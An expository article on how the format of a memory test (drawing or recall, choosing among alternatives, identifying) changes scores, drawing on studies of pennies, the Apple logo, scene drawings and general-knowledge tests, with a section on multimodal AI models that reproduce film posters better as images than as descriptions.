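# How the Format of a Memory Test Changes the Score: Reproducing, Choosing and Identifying

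## Three ways to ask what is remembered

A memory test measures what a person or a system retains of something encountered earlier. There are three basic kinds. In a reproduction test, the subject produces the item without seeing it, by drawing, writing, speaking or generating it. In a selection test, also known as forced choice or multiple choice, the subject picks the right item from several shown together. In an identification test, the subject sees one item and says whether it is the right one, or one seen before. Psychologists usually call reproduction "recall" and the other two "recognition". The formats often give very different scores for the same memory, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which format produced it.

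A much-repeated demonstration comes from *Long-Term Memory for a Common Object*, in which Nickerson and Adams (1979) tested how completely and accurately people remember the visual details of a United States penny. Their subjects had handled pennies for years but had never had to learn the design. The coin has eight main features. The front carries Lincoln's profile, the date, and the inscriptions LIBERTY and IN GOD WE TRUST. The back at the time carried a columned building and the inscriptions UNITED STATES OF AMERICA, E PLURIBUS UNUM and ONE CENT.

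### Five tasks with one coin

Nickerson and Adams first asked 20 people to draw the coin unaided. Marmie, Rully and Healy (1993), in *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*, repeated the task fourteen years later and compared the results, counting a feature as correct only if it was drawn in the right place. By this measure, the original subjects got 39% of the features, or about three of the eight, and the 16 students who did the comparable task in the repetition got 28%. Castel, Nazarian and Blake (2015), in *Attention and Incidental Memory in Everyday Settings*, reproduce some of the drawings, in which people put features in the wrong position or on the wrong side of the coin.

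In the second task, people drew the penny again, this time with a list of its visual features. The list included the word LIBERTY, but they still had to remember which side of the coin it was on and where.

The third task replaced the drawing with a list of possible features, some of them false, and people chose those that appear on a penny. They needed to know only which features are on the coin, not how they are arranged.

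In the fourth test, people looked at an incorrect drawing of a penny and said what was wrong with it. They could see nearly the whole coin and knew the drawing contained an error, and they had to check each part against memory until one didn't match.

In the last task, the one most textbooks and museums have borrowed, people saw a complete, correct drawing of the penny among incorrect ones and had to pick it out. Popular retellings repeat a figure for this task. One of them, iceman's *how well do you know the penny*, a post on a sports website, says that a little over 40% chose correctly from 15 designs. The post is a weak source, but its figure fits the experience of a science museum that gave its visitors the same puzzle. Exploratorium's *What's going on?* (1998) reports that most people choose wrongly.

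Nickerson and Adams judged performance "surprisingly poor on all tasks", but whether 40% is poor depends on what it is compared with. Blind guessing among 15 drawings would succeed about 7% of the time, so a group that scores 40% knows something about pennies, even though most of its members choose wrongly. The 40% for choosing and the 39% for drawing don't show that the tasks are equally hard, because the drawing score is the average share of features that people reproduced, while the choice score is the share of people who picked the correct coin. Someone who remembers three of the eight features could choose rightly or wrongly, depending on which three they are and how the false drawings differ from the true one.

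### What the subject gets, and what is left to find

Of the three formats, reproduction gives the subject the least information. The subject hears the name of an item and must recall its content and arrangement, then put both on paper. An experimenter can help without giving the item away, as Nickerson and Adams did with their list of features. Information given at the test that helps retrieval is called a cue. Strictly speaking, every memory test includes cues, since even the words "a US penny" are one.

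In a selection test, the subject sees the right item among lures, the wrong alternatives that exam writers call distractors. The subject only has to tell them apart, and how much memory that takes depends on the lures. The Exploratorium explains its puzzle by pointing out that nobody needs many details to distinguish a penny from a dime or a quarter. Almost everyone will succeed when the alternatives are those three coins, but most people with the same memory fail when a penny is shown among near-copies of itself. Partial knowledge also helps more in selection than in drawing. Someone who is sure only that Lincoln faces right can rule out every drawing in which he faces left and guess among the rest, which is why selection scores need a correction for guessing.

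In an identification test, the subject sees one item, with no alternatives to compare it with, and decides whether it matches memory well enough to say "yes". People differ in how close a match they require. None of the five penny tasks is a pure identification test, which would show a single drawing, true or false, and ask whether it is the penny. The error-finding task comes close, but its subjects already knew that the drawing was false, which is what an identification test would have asked them to decide. The feature list combines identification with selection. People saw the candidates together, as in selection, but could accept or reject each one separately because several were right.

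### Stored and accessible

A drawing without the word LIBERTY may come from someone who has no record of the word, or from someone who has it and could not bring it to mind. Information is stored if some cue can bring it out, and accessible if the cue in use does. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, gave the distinction its classic experimental demonstration. (Their term for "stored" was "available".)

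They tested 948 high-school students in the Toronto area and kept the records of 929. Each student heard one of nine lists from a tape recorder. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words, and each category's name came before its words. One list, for example, began with four-footed animals (cow, rat) and went on to weapons (bomb, cannon). The students knew that they had to remember the words and could ignore the category names. After the list, half of the students in each class found numbered blank lines in their booklets, while the other half found the category names, in the original order, with blank lines under each. No student knew beforehand which kind of test to expect. Until then the two halves had heard the same words under the same conditions, so any difference in their scores had to arise at retrieval.

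Tulving and Pearlstone compared recall with and without category names, rather than simply comparing recall with recognition. A recognition test shows subjects the item, so answering "yes, that was on the list" does not show that they remembered enough to reproduce it. The category name "weapons" does not include the word "cannon", so students had to produce that word themselves whether or not they were given the category name.

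Students given the category names recalled more words on all nine lists. The difference was statistically reliable on every list except the one with 12 words in three categories, where there was little to lose track of. The advantage was larger for longer lists and smaller when there were more words per category. It was greatest for the list of 48 words that each belonged to a different category. Students with the names recalled about 35 of those words and students without them about 16, a difference of 19.8 words before rounding, or an increase of 126%.

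Lucky guesses can explain only a small part of the gain from category names. A student who had forgotten the list might still write "bomb" when asked for a weapon, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from published norms of the words that people give as free associations to each category. On the list with the smallest reliable difference, 24 words in six categories, students given the names recalled 15.1 words and students without them 13.4. The students with names also wrote 3.1 more words altogether, on average, but by the norms only 0.16 of those extra words should have been correct by luck, about a tenth of the actual gain of 1.7 words. On the longest list, the average word came up as an association with a probability of at most 7.8%. One guess for each of the 32 or so words that uncued students missed would therefore have added about 2.5 words to the score, while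 the category names added almost 20.

All the students then took a second test with the category names provided. Those who had seen the names on the first test averaged 21.20 words, compared with 21.17 before, so a second attempt alone did not help. Those seeing the names for the first time improved on every list except the shortest one divided into three categories, but did not quite catch up with the others. Tulving and Pearlstone declined to analyse this result further because a first attempt under different conditions may have changed what the students had stored in memory.

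Tulving and Pearlstone split the score into the number of categories from which a student recalled at least one word and the average number of words recalled from each of those categories. On the lists with more than one word per category, the second number averaged 2.32 both with and without the category names. The names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed entirely, but didn't help them recall more words within a category. A cue therefore helps people recall only some of what they remember, and the cued score, like the uncued one, is not a full inventory of memory.

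Access also varies from one moment to the next when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row; they recalled only about 50% of the words all three times. Even the item itself can fail as a cue. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people studied 48 pairs of words until they had gone through them twice without error, but then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words in the pairs.

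One success with any cue proves that the information was stored, but failure with every cue tried does not prove that it was not, because an untried cue might work.

### Four causes of a low score

A subject can score low because they never stored the detail, the cue did not help them retrieve it, they withheld an answer, or the scoring was strict. Studies of coins and other everyday objects include examples of all four.

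The usual textbook explanation is that people never stored the penny's details. Macmillan's *An Example of Encoding Failure*, a caption to the choice among drawings, says most Americans probably cannot find the real coin because they never took in its exact features, rather than because they forgot them. People could probably do without the details, since size, colour and edge are enough to tell American coins apart, as Rubin and Kontis (1983) point out in *A schema for common cents*. They had 125 students draw the penny, nickel, dime and quarter. On the penny, 70 students made Lincoln face left and only 42 made him face right, as he does on the real coin. The most common layout for the front was the same for all four coins, though the real ones differ. Another 75 students, who designed imaginary coins worth 2, 7 or 20 cents, arrived at the same layout. The students seem to have drawn a coin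 in general, with little specific memory of the penny to correct it. Rubin and Kontis caution that they inferred this common pattern from a group, so it may not exist in any single student's memory.

Castel and colleagues describe a cue that failed to retrieve what people remembered, using an example from their own workplace at the University of California, Los Angeles. People who worked in an eight-storey building drew the button panel of its lift very badly, but picked it out from several options more often than chance. When the experimenters took them into the lift and covered the labels, most could point to the buttons for their own floor and the eighth, but they were very poor at locating the others, including the first. The drawings had therefore understated what people knew, though they still could not remember much of the panel when it was in front of them.

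A blank does not show whether a subject withheld an answer or had none to give. Experimenters can only encourage subjects to answer. Marmie and colleagues told anyone who stopped drawing before the two minutes were up to keep trying. Rubin and Kontis encouraged their students to put down every detail, and as a result a few filled the empty spaces with things like "Have a nice day", which they must have known was wrong. Willingness to answer also changes with the format. With Tulving and Pearlstone's list of 24 words in six categories, students wrote an average of 2.6 wrong words from the right categories when given the category names, and 1.2 without them. The names had made people more willing to write as well as better at retrieving. The response criterion is how much evidence a subject requires before giving an answer, and a change in it can be mistaken for a change in memory.

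The effect of strict scoring is the easiest to measure because nobody has to be tested again. Marmie and colleagues scored every drawing twice. Under the lenient rule, a feature counted if it appeared anywhere in the drawing. Under the strict rule, it also had to be in the right place, and the head had to face the right way. IN GOD WE TRUST drawn on the back of the penny, for example, earned a point only under the lenient rule. The same penny drawings scored 61% under the lenient rule and 28.5% under the strict one. Rubin and Kontis's students also generally drew the right inscriptions on their coins but put them in the wrong places.

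Three of these causes can be tested directly, by rescoring the answers, pressing people to guess, or trying another cue. That a detail was never stored can be inferred only when the other causes don't explain the score, and a better cue might still show that it was stored. Another approach is to test how well people can draw a coin they have certainly studied.

### A dime studied for one minute

Marmie and colleagues did this with 32 undergraduates at the University of Colorado. They chose a 1941 Liberty dime because it has all the kinds of features that a penny has, and most students of that age had never seen one. Each student studied the dime for one minute. Half drew it immediately afterwards and again a week later, and the other half drew it only a week later. Everyone also drew a penny in the first session, some before studying the dime and some after. They had two minutes to draw each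 coin.

The students got 69% of the dime and 28.5% of the penny right by strict scoring, and 81% and 61% by lenient scoring. Among those who drew the dime again a week later, the strict score fell from 84% to 54% and the lenient score from 88% to 76%, so they forgot the positions of features much faster than the features themselves. Both scores were still higher than those for the penny, and the strict score was nearly double. People needed less than a minute of study to do better on the dime. Marmie and Healy (2004), in *Memory for common objects*, varied the study time between 15 and 60 seconds, and even 15 seconds was enough for higher scores on the dime than on the unstudied penny.

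This result rules out several explanations for people's poor memory of the penny. The students had the same drawing skill, the same two minutes and the same scoring rules for both coins, and the dime's design was no simpler. If people can draw a coin after briefly trying to memorize it, coins are not inherently hard to remember or draw. Marmie and Healy attribute the poor memory to incidental exposure, since people see the penny constantly but never attend to its details.

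In the week between the sessions, 24 of the 32 students did something relevant, by their own report. Sixteen had looked at a penny that same day to check their drawing, five had studied coins, and three had made an effort to remember the dime. This does not affect the drawings made in the first session, but it makes the durability of the memory less certain. A more serious problem is that deliberate study may both put details into memory and make them easier to find later, particularly for someone who has just struggled to draw a penny. (Students who had drawn the penny first did remember the dime better.) Because Marmie and colleagues tested both coins by reproduction alone, their scores cannot separate better storage from better access.

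The students who drew the dime before the penny included more of the penny's features than those who drew the penny first, though nobody had studied a penny. The dime's inscriptions may have cued knowledge of the penny that the students already had. Or the students may have carried the inscriptions over from one coin to the other, and been right because the two coins share them. The gain appeared only under lenient scoring. Drawing the dime first did not help the students put the inscriptions in the right places on the penny, which they could not have learned from the dime.

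So the penny probably involves two cases. People seem to remember a fair amount of what is written on American coins, and a cue can help them recall more, but they remember very little about where the words appear on the penny. The positions are the best candidate for something never properly stored. Neither unaided drawing nor an earlier drawing of a similar coin brought them out, and 15 seconds of deliberate study led to better results for a coin that most of the students had never seen.

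## Asking for reproduction: drawings and free recall

In a reproduction test, an experimenter may ask for a single item or for everything people remember from a set, in any order (free recall). The answers are easy to collect but harder to score, because a drawing has no obvious numerical value. Scorers have to decide what counts as right, how much of a bad drawing to blame on poor drawing skill, and how much of a good one to credit to general knowledge. These decisions can change the score a lot. The score for Marmie and colleagues' penny drawings fell by more than half under a stricter rule.

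### Instructions, time and paper

Rubin and Kontis gave their students sheets printed with blank circles, one for each side of each coin, and asked them to draw every detail and inscription as close as possible to its real position. They told the students that artistic ability did not matter. The circles were a small cue, since they showed that both sides of each coin needed filling. In *The Apple of the mind's eye*, a study of memory for the Apple logo, Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015) gave students plain paper, so the students had to draw the outline too. The experimenters first checked that nothing in the room carried the logo.

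Marmie and colleagues gave people two minutes per coin, while Blake and colleagues set no time limit. A time limit makes sessions comparable, but slow drawers may lose points for things they remember. When people have many items to draw, the order of work also matters. Bainbridge, Hall and Baker (2019), in *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall*, asked participants to sketch rough outlines of all the pictures they could remember before filling in detail. Otherwise, someone who spends ten minutes perfecting the first picture may forget the last before drawing it.

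### One perfect logo in 85

Blake and colleagues tested 85 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, 52 of whom used only Apple products, 10 only PCs, and 23 some of both. Each student drew the Apple logo from memory and rated their confidence in the drawing from 1 to 10. Two of the experimenters scored the drawings on a 14-point rubric, which they had built by comparing an ordinary picture of an apple with the logo. The rubric gave four points for the outline, four for the bite, five for the leaf, and one for leaving out the stem, which the logo lacks.

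One student earned all 14 points, and only seven made three errors or fewer. By all-or-nothing scoring, about 1% of the students could draw the logo. When the same drawings were scored feature by feature, the Apple users averaged 8.27 points, the PC users 7.20 and the mixed group 6.96, differences too small to be statistically reliable. The average weighted by group size is about 7.8 points, or 56%. The 1% is the share of students who could reproduce the logo exactly, while the 56% is closer to how much of it they remembered.

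Even the second figure needs careful interpretation, because people earn three of the 14 points by leaving out a stem, teeth marks around the bite, and a vein in the leaf. A plain circle would earn three points if the rubric were applied literally. Across this experiment and a smaller second one, these three omissions accounted for about 2.6 of the average drawing's 7.9 points. By contrast, only 12% of drawings had a bite of the right size, 14% had the right curves at the bottom, and 16% had the right curves at the top. Those points depend partly on drawing skill and partly on how strict the scorer is.

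General knowledge also affects the score. A student who remembers only that the logo is an apple may well add a leaf, which earns a point, and a stem, which loses one. A third of the drawings had a stem, so Blake and colleagues suggested that people had blended the logo with their idea of a real apple. They had no comparison group drawing an ordinary apple, so we don't know how many points someone could earn from that idea alone. The most informative features are probably the side of the bite and the direction of the leaf, because they take no skill to draw and can't be inferred from knowing what real apples look like.

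The second experiment, with 26 students, added a confidence rating before the drawing. The students rated their ability to draw the logo at 8.58 out of 10 beforehand and 5.54 afterwards. They drew about as well as the first group, averaging 8.08 points. Their scores correlated with their confidence after drawing (r = 0.59) but not reliably with their confidence beforehand (r = 0.29), though with so few people the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. The three-point fall in the ratings is much clearer evidence that people's confidence before drawing something is a poor guide to whether they can draw it.

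### Drawing the logo and choosing it

After drawing, the students turned their sheets over and picked the logo out of eight versions, which covered every combination of two leaf directions, a bite on the left or right, and two bottom shapes. In the first experiment 47% chose correctly, and in the second 42%, compared with 12.5% expected from blind guessing. The students were more confident in their choices than in their drawings, but their confidence in a choice had almost no relation to whether it was right (r = 0.06 in the first experiment).

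Most of the gap between the 47% of students who chose the correct logo and the 1% who drew it perfectly comes from the scoring, because a perfect drawing needed 14 features and a correct choice only three. A fairer comparison would count the drawings that had those three features right. Blake and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their published rates, which pool the 111 students of both experiments, allow a rough estimate. The leaf pointed the right way in 47.75% of the drawings, the bite was on the right in 58.56%, and the bottom was correctly uneven in 49.55%. If the three features were independent, the share of students with all three right would be 0.4775 × 0.5856 × 0.4955, or about 14%.

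Some of those students failed because they drew no leaf or no bite at all, a mistake they could not have made when choosing among the eight versions. Counting leaf direction only in drawings with a leaf, and bite side only in drawings with a bite, raises the estimate to about 22%. Luck does not obviously explain the rest of the gap, because someone who drew a leaf, a bite and a base but decided each detail by tossing a coin would get all three right one time in eight, the same as someone guessing among the eight versions.

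But the assumption of independence is weak, because people who know the logo well probably get several features right together. In the extreme case, everyone who drew the leaf correctly also drew the other two features correctly. The share with all three would then be 47.75%, and there would be no gap between drawing and choosing.

*Recall and Recognition on Minimalism* (Iancu and Iancu, 2017) replicated the study with 198 computer science and social science students in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, about 28% of whom owned an iPhone. It reported that 18.8% drew the Apple logo perfectly and 39.9% picked it out of twelve versions, where guessing would give about 8%. The students' confidence again fell after drawing, from 6.79 to 5.85, and then rose to 7.69 after they chose a version.

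The jump from 1% to 18.8% perfect drawings is probably due more to the scoring than to better memory among the Romanian students. Iancu and Iancu scored 12 features, having dropped the two curves that nearly everyone in Los Angeles got wrong, and they accepted the size of the bite in 81% of drawings, compared with 12% for Blake and colleagues. If the features were independent, multiplying the 12 rates would give about 8% of students with everything right, less than half the share who did. Features therefore tend to be right together, and the true American figure for all three is likely to be higher than 14% or 22%. Choosing was probably still easier than drawing, but by less than the gap in raw scores.

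The best evidence would be a count of the students who succeeded at both tasks, but Iancu and Iancu give two conflicting counts. In one place they write that 37 students drew the logo perfectly and that 30 of them (81.1%) also chose it correctly. In another they write that 37 students did both and 10 more drew it correctly but chose wrongly. In either version, some students drew every listed feature and then picked the wrong logo (7 in the first, 10 in the second).

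### Scenes, with controls for skill and guesswork

Bainbridge and colleagues accounted for drawing skill and general knowledge by testing extra groups of people, rather than by writing a rubric that allowed for both. In their main experiment, 30 adults each studied 30 photographs of different kinds of scene, such as a kitchen or a golf course, for ten seconds per photograph. They knew a memory test would follow but not that they would have to draw. They then repeated strings of digits aloud for about 11 minutes, to keep them from rehearsing descriptions of the pictures. After that, they drew as many scenes in as much detail as they could, using a pen and coloured pencils, with no time limit. They could also label things.

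Thousands of people recruited online scored the drawings without knowing how each had been made. For each drawing, 24 of them saw three photographs of the same kind of scene and picked the one they thought it showed. A drawing counted as a successful recall only if most of the 24 picked the right photograph. This rule is objective and needs no list of features, but a well-remembered scene counts as forgotten if the drawing is too clumsy to match to its photograph.

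By this standard, people recalled an average of 12.1 of the 30 scenes (range 5 to 20). The experimenters then gave them the name of the most prominent object in each scene, such as the bed in a bedroom, and they drew another 5.7 scenes. Scorers matched these drawings almost as well as the first set (80.3% against 84.3%). As with Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, the cues helped people recall things they had stored but could not recall unaided.

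Three other sets of drawings help in interpreting the scores. In the first, people drew each kind of scene from its name, without having seen the photographs. In the second, people drew each photograph one second after studying it, and in the third, they drew with the photograph in front of them. Separate groups of scorers marked which objects from the photograph appeared in each drawing and which ones people had added.

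| Drawing made | People | Scorers who matched it correctly | Objects from the photograph included | Wrong objects added per person, all drawings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the name of the scene only | 15 | 30.7% | 26.5% | 58.4 |
| From memory after about 11 minutes | 30 | 84.3% | 37.4% | 1.83 |
| From memory after one second | 30 | 96.0% | 42.1% | 1.11 |
| With the photograph in view | 24 | 92.5% | 51.5% | 1.80 |

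The drawings made from names alone show how well people can do by guessing. Scorers matched them to the right photographs about one time in three, which is chance level, so knowing what a kitchen looks like does not help anyone draw a particular kitchen. But people who had never seen the photograph still drew about a quarter of the objects in it, because most kitchens contain much the same things.

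The drawings made with the photograph in view measure skill and patience. Even while looking at a scene, people drew only 51.5% of the objects in it. The 37.4% for drawings from memory is therefore low compared with 100% but fairly good compared with 51.5%. Researchers would need at least these two groups to interpret a percentage from a drawing test.

People drawing from memory rarely invented objects. They added an average of 0.19 wrong objects per picture after the delay, compared with 0.06 when they could see the photograph. They also put objects in nearly the right places. The centre of a remembered object was off by 6.5% of the picture's width and 9.9% of its height, compared with 4.5% and 6.6% when people copied a visible photograph, and about 30% in each direction for random placement.

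The one-second and 11-minute conditions differed in more than the delay. The people who drew immediately held one picture in mind at a time, and after the first few trials they knew what they would have to do. Bainbridge and colleagues acknowledge that practice and memory load, as well as forgetting, may account for the difference in results.

At the end, the people in the main experiment also took an identification test on the same material. They saw the 30 photographs that they had studied, mixed with 30 new ones of the same kinds of scene, and called each old or new. Their hit rate, the share of old photographs that they correctly called old, was 90.6%, and their false-alarm rate, the share of new ones that they wrongly called old, was 10.2%. So they recognised about 27 of the 30 scenes but had drawn only 12 without help. (The drawing came first and may have helped them later.)

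The number of people who recognised a photograph was almost unrelated to the number who drew it, with a correlation of −0.08 across the study's 60 photographs. Across the 30 people, the number of scenes drawn and the number recognised correlated at 0.30. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, but with 30 people, most of them near the top of the recognition scale, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Bainbridge and colleagues had picked half of the photographs because people in earlier studies recognised them especially often, and half because people rarely did. In the identification test, people again recognised more of the first kind, on average 14.2 out of 15 against 13.0. They also drew more of the first kind, 6.4 against 5.7, but that difference could be chance.

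### Errors that nobody thought to offer

A selection test can reveal only the mistakes that its author has included among the lures. The eight Apple logos tested whether students remembered the side of the bite, but none of the logos had a stem, which a third of the students had just drawn. Bainbridge and colleagues make the same complaint about identification tests with pictures, because experimenters choose the new photographs based on their own assumptions about what people remember.

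Rubin and Kontis's coin study shows the kinds of errors people make when they can draw freely. The researchers divided each face of a coin into 12 locations and recorded every inscription the students drew, right or wrong, and where they put it. The students drew 500 coin fronts and wrote the coin's value on the front 91 times, though no American coin then in use had its value there. In the typical drawing, the value was along the bottom edge and LIBERTY was missing. An experimenter writing lures for a coin test might well have moved the date or turned Lincoln's head, but the test would have revealed this mistake only if the experimenter had thought to include it.

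The drawings also show which features go together. Most students put the date on the right of the coin, whichever way the head faced. Thirty put it on the left, and in 29 of those drawings the head also faced left. A table of separate scores for the date and the head would not show this pattern. Rubin and Kontis take it as a sign that people remember some relations between the parts of a coin as well as the parts themselves.

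Their scoring also sensibly avoided testing drawing skill. They recorded only which way the face looked, not whether the portrait resembled Lincoln or Jefferson. Some students still seem to have worried about their portraits, since 38 of the stray inscriptions on the drawings were presidents' names, many of them apparently added to identify an otherwise unrecognisable face. Like Bainbridge and colleagues' drawings from scene names, the imaginary coins that some students designed show what people can produce from general knowledge alone.

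### Permission to leave a blank

When people can draw what they like, they may leave things out because they are unsure as well as because they have forgotten. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994), in *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, point out that experiments often confuse the effect of this freedom to leave things out with the effect of the format. In free recall people can skip anything, while most multiple-choice tests make them answer every question. The two tests therefore usually differ both in whether people produce or select the answer and in whether they can withhold it.

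When people can withhold answers, a test needs two scores. Quantity is the share of all items that people reported correctly, and accuracy is the share of their reported answers that were correct. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) give the example of someone who studies 50 words and writes down 40, of which 36 were on the list. The quantity score is 36 out of 50, or 72%, and the accuracy score is 36 out of 40, or 90%. If everyone has to answer every question, the two scores are the same.

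In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) report an experiment that separates the effect of test format from the effect of being free to skip questions. They gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. About half of the students wrote their answers, and the others chose from five alternatives. In the first round, everyone had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right. They then took the same test again, but could skip questions. Each right answer now earned one shekel, while a wrong answer cost some students one shekel and the rest ten.

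| | Every question answered | Free to skip, small penalty: quantity | Free to skip, small penalty: accuracy | Free to skip, large penalty: quantity | Free to skip, large penalty: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 46.7% | 38.0% | 76.4% | 38.5% | 88.1% |
| Selection from five | 63.5% | 47.3% | 84.4% | 43.6% | 91.1% |

When students were free to skip questions, they gave fewer right answers, but the drop in wrong answers was much larger. With the small penalty, those who wrote their answers got 38.0% of the questions right, compared with 46.7% for all the writers when they had to answer, but 76.4% of what they wrote was now correct. After combining the two formats and adjusting for differences in first-round performance, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. The writers' unadjusted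 scores show no drop in quantity under the larger penalty, because the students facing it had happened to do better in the first round.

The same table explains an old disagreement. Laboratory psychologists had long found that people do better when they choose an answer than when they recall it, while researchers on eyewitnesses trusted a witness's free account more than answers to pointed questions. Both are right when free recall is compared with compulsory choice, as it is in most studies. Choosing gives the higher quantity (63.5% against 38.0%) and recall the higher accuracy (76.4% against 63.5%). But when both groups could skip questions, the students who chose were at least as accurate as those who wrote, so free recall had looked more trustworthy because it let people leave out answers. In Koriat and Goldsmith's three earlier experiments, the two formats had been virtually equal in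 accuracy when both allowed skipping.

The benefit of permission to withhold answers depends on how well people can tell their good answers from their bad ones. On average, the students had rated the answers they later volunteered as 89% likely to be right, and those they later withheld as 29%. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better when they wrote answers than when they chose them, with scores of 0.87 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). Students who wrote their answers used the lowest confidence rating more than twice as often as those who chose from options, perhaps because people can more easily tell that they don't know an answer when they see no plausible alternatives.

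Drawing tests usually allow the same freedom, and the people in Bainbridge and colleagues' study seem to have used it cautiously. They drew fewer than half of the scenes, but about 99% of the objects they drew had been in the photographs, based on averages of 151.3 right and 1.83 wrong per person. Rubin and Kontis asked their students for every detail, which pushed them to be less cautious. Either instruction is acceptable, but an experimenter who counts only correct features cannot tell a cautious person from a forgetful one. An experimenter could adapt the Haifa procedure to drawings by having people fill in every part and then mark the parts they would vouch for.

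### Pictures and words from AI models

A reproduction test also requires the experimenter to choose a medium. Bainbridge and colleagues chose drawing because a word or a short description captures little of what a picture in memory contains. The choice can matter even more with AI models. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found that models that can both write text and generate images could produce a familiar picture much better than they could describe it.

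Their first test used nine well-known film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*, and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT web interface as of August 2025. In separate conversations, they had the model generate each poster as an image and describe it in words. It had no copy of the poster and did not search the web. The description prompt asked the model to be accurate and leave out anything not on the poster.

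Aerni and colleagues used the same rubric for images and written descriptions so that they could compare the two. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, first compared each image and description with the real poster, noted what was right, wrong, missing or invented, and merged these notes into a single list of requirements. For the second Harry Potter film, one requirement was that Harry should be holding the Sword of Gryffindor. The image got this right, but the description gave him a wand. Invented details became negative requirements, such as that Draco Malfoy should not appear. Claude then graded both versions against the list. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times for each poster and checked and corrected the rubrics by hand.

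The images failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions about 45%. Around three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, even though the model was told to stick to what was there. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the model was free to withhold details but rarely did.

Two parts of the method favour the images. When the interface offered more than one image, the researchers kept the one closest to the poster, although they say the differences were usually minor. The negative requirements were also based on mistakes the model had already made, nearly all of them in the descriptions, so the descriptions were almost certain to fail them. When those requirements are excluded from one round of grading, using the published counts, the descriptions fail 43 of the remaining 122 requirements (35%) and the images fail 6 (5%). Both rates are lower than before,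 but the descriptions still fail about seven times as often.

These results came from a single commercial model, and the other image generators Aerni and colleagues tried could not reproduce the posters well enough to be included. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how GPT-5 produces images, or how often its training data included each poster as a picture and as a description. To control for this, the researchers trained two smaller models whose workings are public, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on material they had invented.

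One set consisted of 600 artificial portraits, each with an invented name. The portraits covered every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five kinds of accessory. The models learned to generate each face from its name. Training changed only the part of each model that handles language, so the new knowledge could not be stored in a separate image component. Given a name, the trained models drew faces with mostly correct features. On multiple-choice questions about the same features of the same people, they were about a third as accurate, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

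The other set tested whether the models had memorised whole pictures. Each of its 840 images combined a shape, a position, a colour and a background pattern, and each of these had a made-up name. The models trained on 80% of the combinations and could then generate most of the others, so they had learned what the separate words stood for. Yet Janus-Pro, which put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, did worse than guessing when asked which position a word referred to. It named 23% of shapes correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

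These models had been trained only to produce a picture from a name, not to answer questions about what they had learned. Aerni and colleagues suspect something similar with the posters, since a web page is more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a careful description of the poster. People did better at picking or recognising the logo and the scenes than at producing them, but here the models scored higher on reproduction than on selection, even with the help of guessing, because they had to reproduce in pictures and select in words.

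## Asking for a choice among alternatives

A selection test is easy to score because each answer is either right or wrong. The experimenter makes most of the decisions that affect the score when writing the test, and the choice of lures matters most.

### Writing the test

The number of alternatives sets the chance level, which is 50% with two, 25% with four and 12.5% with eight. Lucky guesses also make scores less precise. Suppose someone knows half of a subject, answers 100 questions drawn at random from it, and guesses whenever they don't know. After a correction for guessing, their score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 8.7 percentage points with two alternatives, 6.5 with four and 5.7 with eight. If guesses never succeeded, it would be 5. Going beyond four alternatives therefore adds little precision, and every extra lure has to be plausible, because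 one that nobody would choose lowers the calculated chance level without changing the real odds of a lucky guess.

The features of the lures can also give the answer away. *Literacy Training of Kindergarten Children With Pencil, Keyboard or Tablet Stylus* describes a good way to prevent this. Each child saw a letter they had practised, its mirror image, a version with a small change such as an extra or missing line, and the mirror image of that version. Two options faced each way and two had each shape, so neither direction nor complexity gave away the answer. The method doesn't work for letters such as O and H, which look the same in a mirror, and the researchers left five of their 16 letters out of the test.

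If the lures had instead been a mirror image, a letter with an extra line and a letter with a line missing, each mistake would have appeared in only one option. A child who had never learned the letter could then have found it by choosing the option most like the others. The options in multiple-choice benchmarks for AI models can also give away the answer. A simple check is to give the test to people who have never seen the item, since they should score at chance.

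The position of the correct answer can also give it away. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, decided at random whether the old picture in each pair went on the left or the right. That works well over 160 pairs, but in a short test it is safer to use each position equally often and shuffle the order. When each person answers only one question, as with the penny, the experimenter can vary the position from person to person.

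Most selection tests have no "none of these" option. Dewey explains in *Summary from Ebbinghaus to Encoding* that forcing people to choose removes the effect of differences in their response criterion. A "none of these" option brings that effect back, because someone who half recognises an alternative has to decide whether the resemblance is close enough. The test also needs some questions to which "none of these" is the right answer, and it no longer has a simple chance level, since cautious people will use the option more than others. The option is still worth including when the right item may be absent, as in a police line-up.

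### The correction for guessing

Let p be the share of questions that people answer correctly, m the number of alternatives, and p′ the share of questions to which they know the answer. Assume that people either know an answer and choose it, or know nothing and pick at random. They then get p′ of the questions right through knowledge, and one in m of the remaining 1 − p′ through luck:

p = p′ + (1 − p′)/m

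Collecting the terms in p′ gives p − 1/m = p′(1 − 1/m), and therefore

p′ = (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

The chance-corrected score is 0 at chance level and 1 when every answer is correct. In the Apple logo study, 47% of students chose correctly among eight versions, so the corrected score is (0.47 − 0.125)/0.875, or about 39%. If the students who didn't know the logo guessed at random among the eight versions, about 39% of all students knew it and another 8% guessed correctly.

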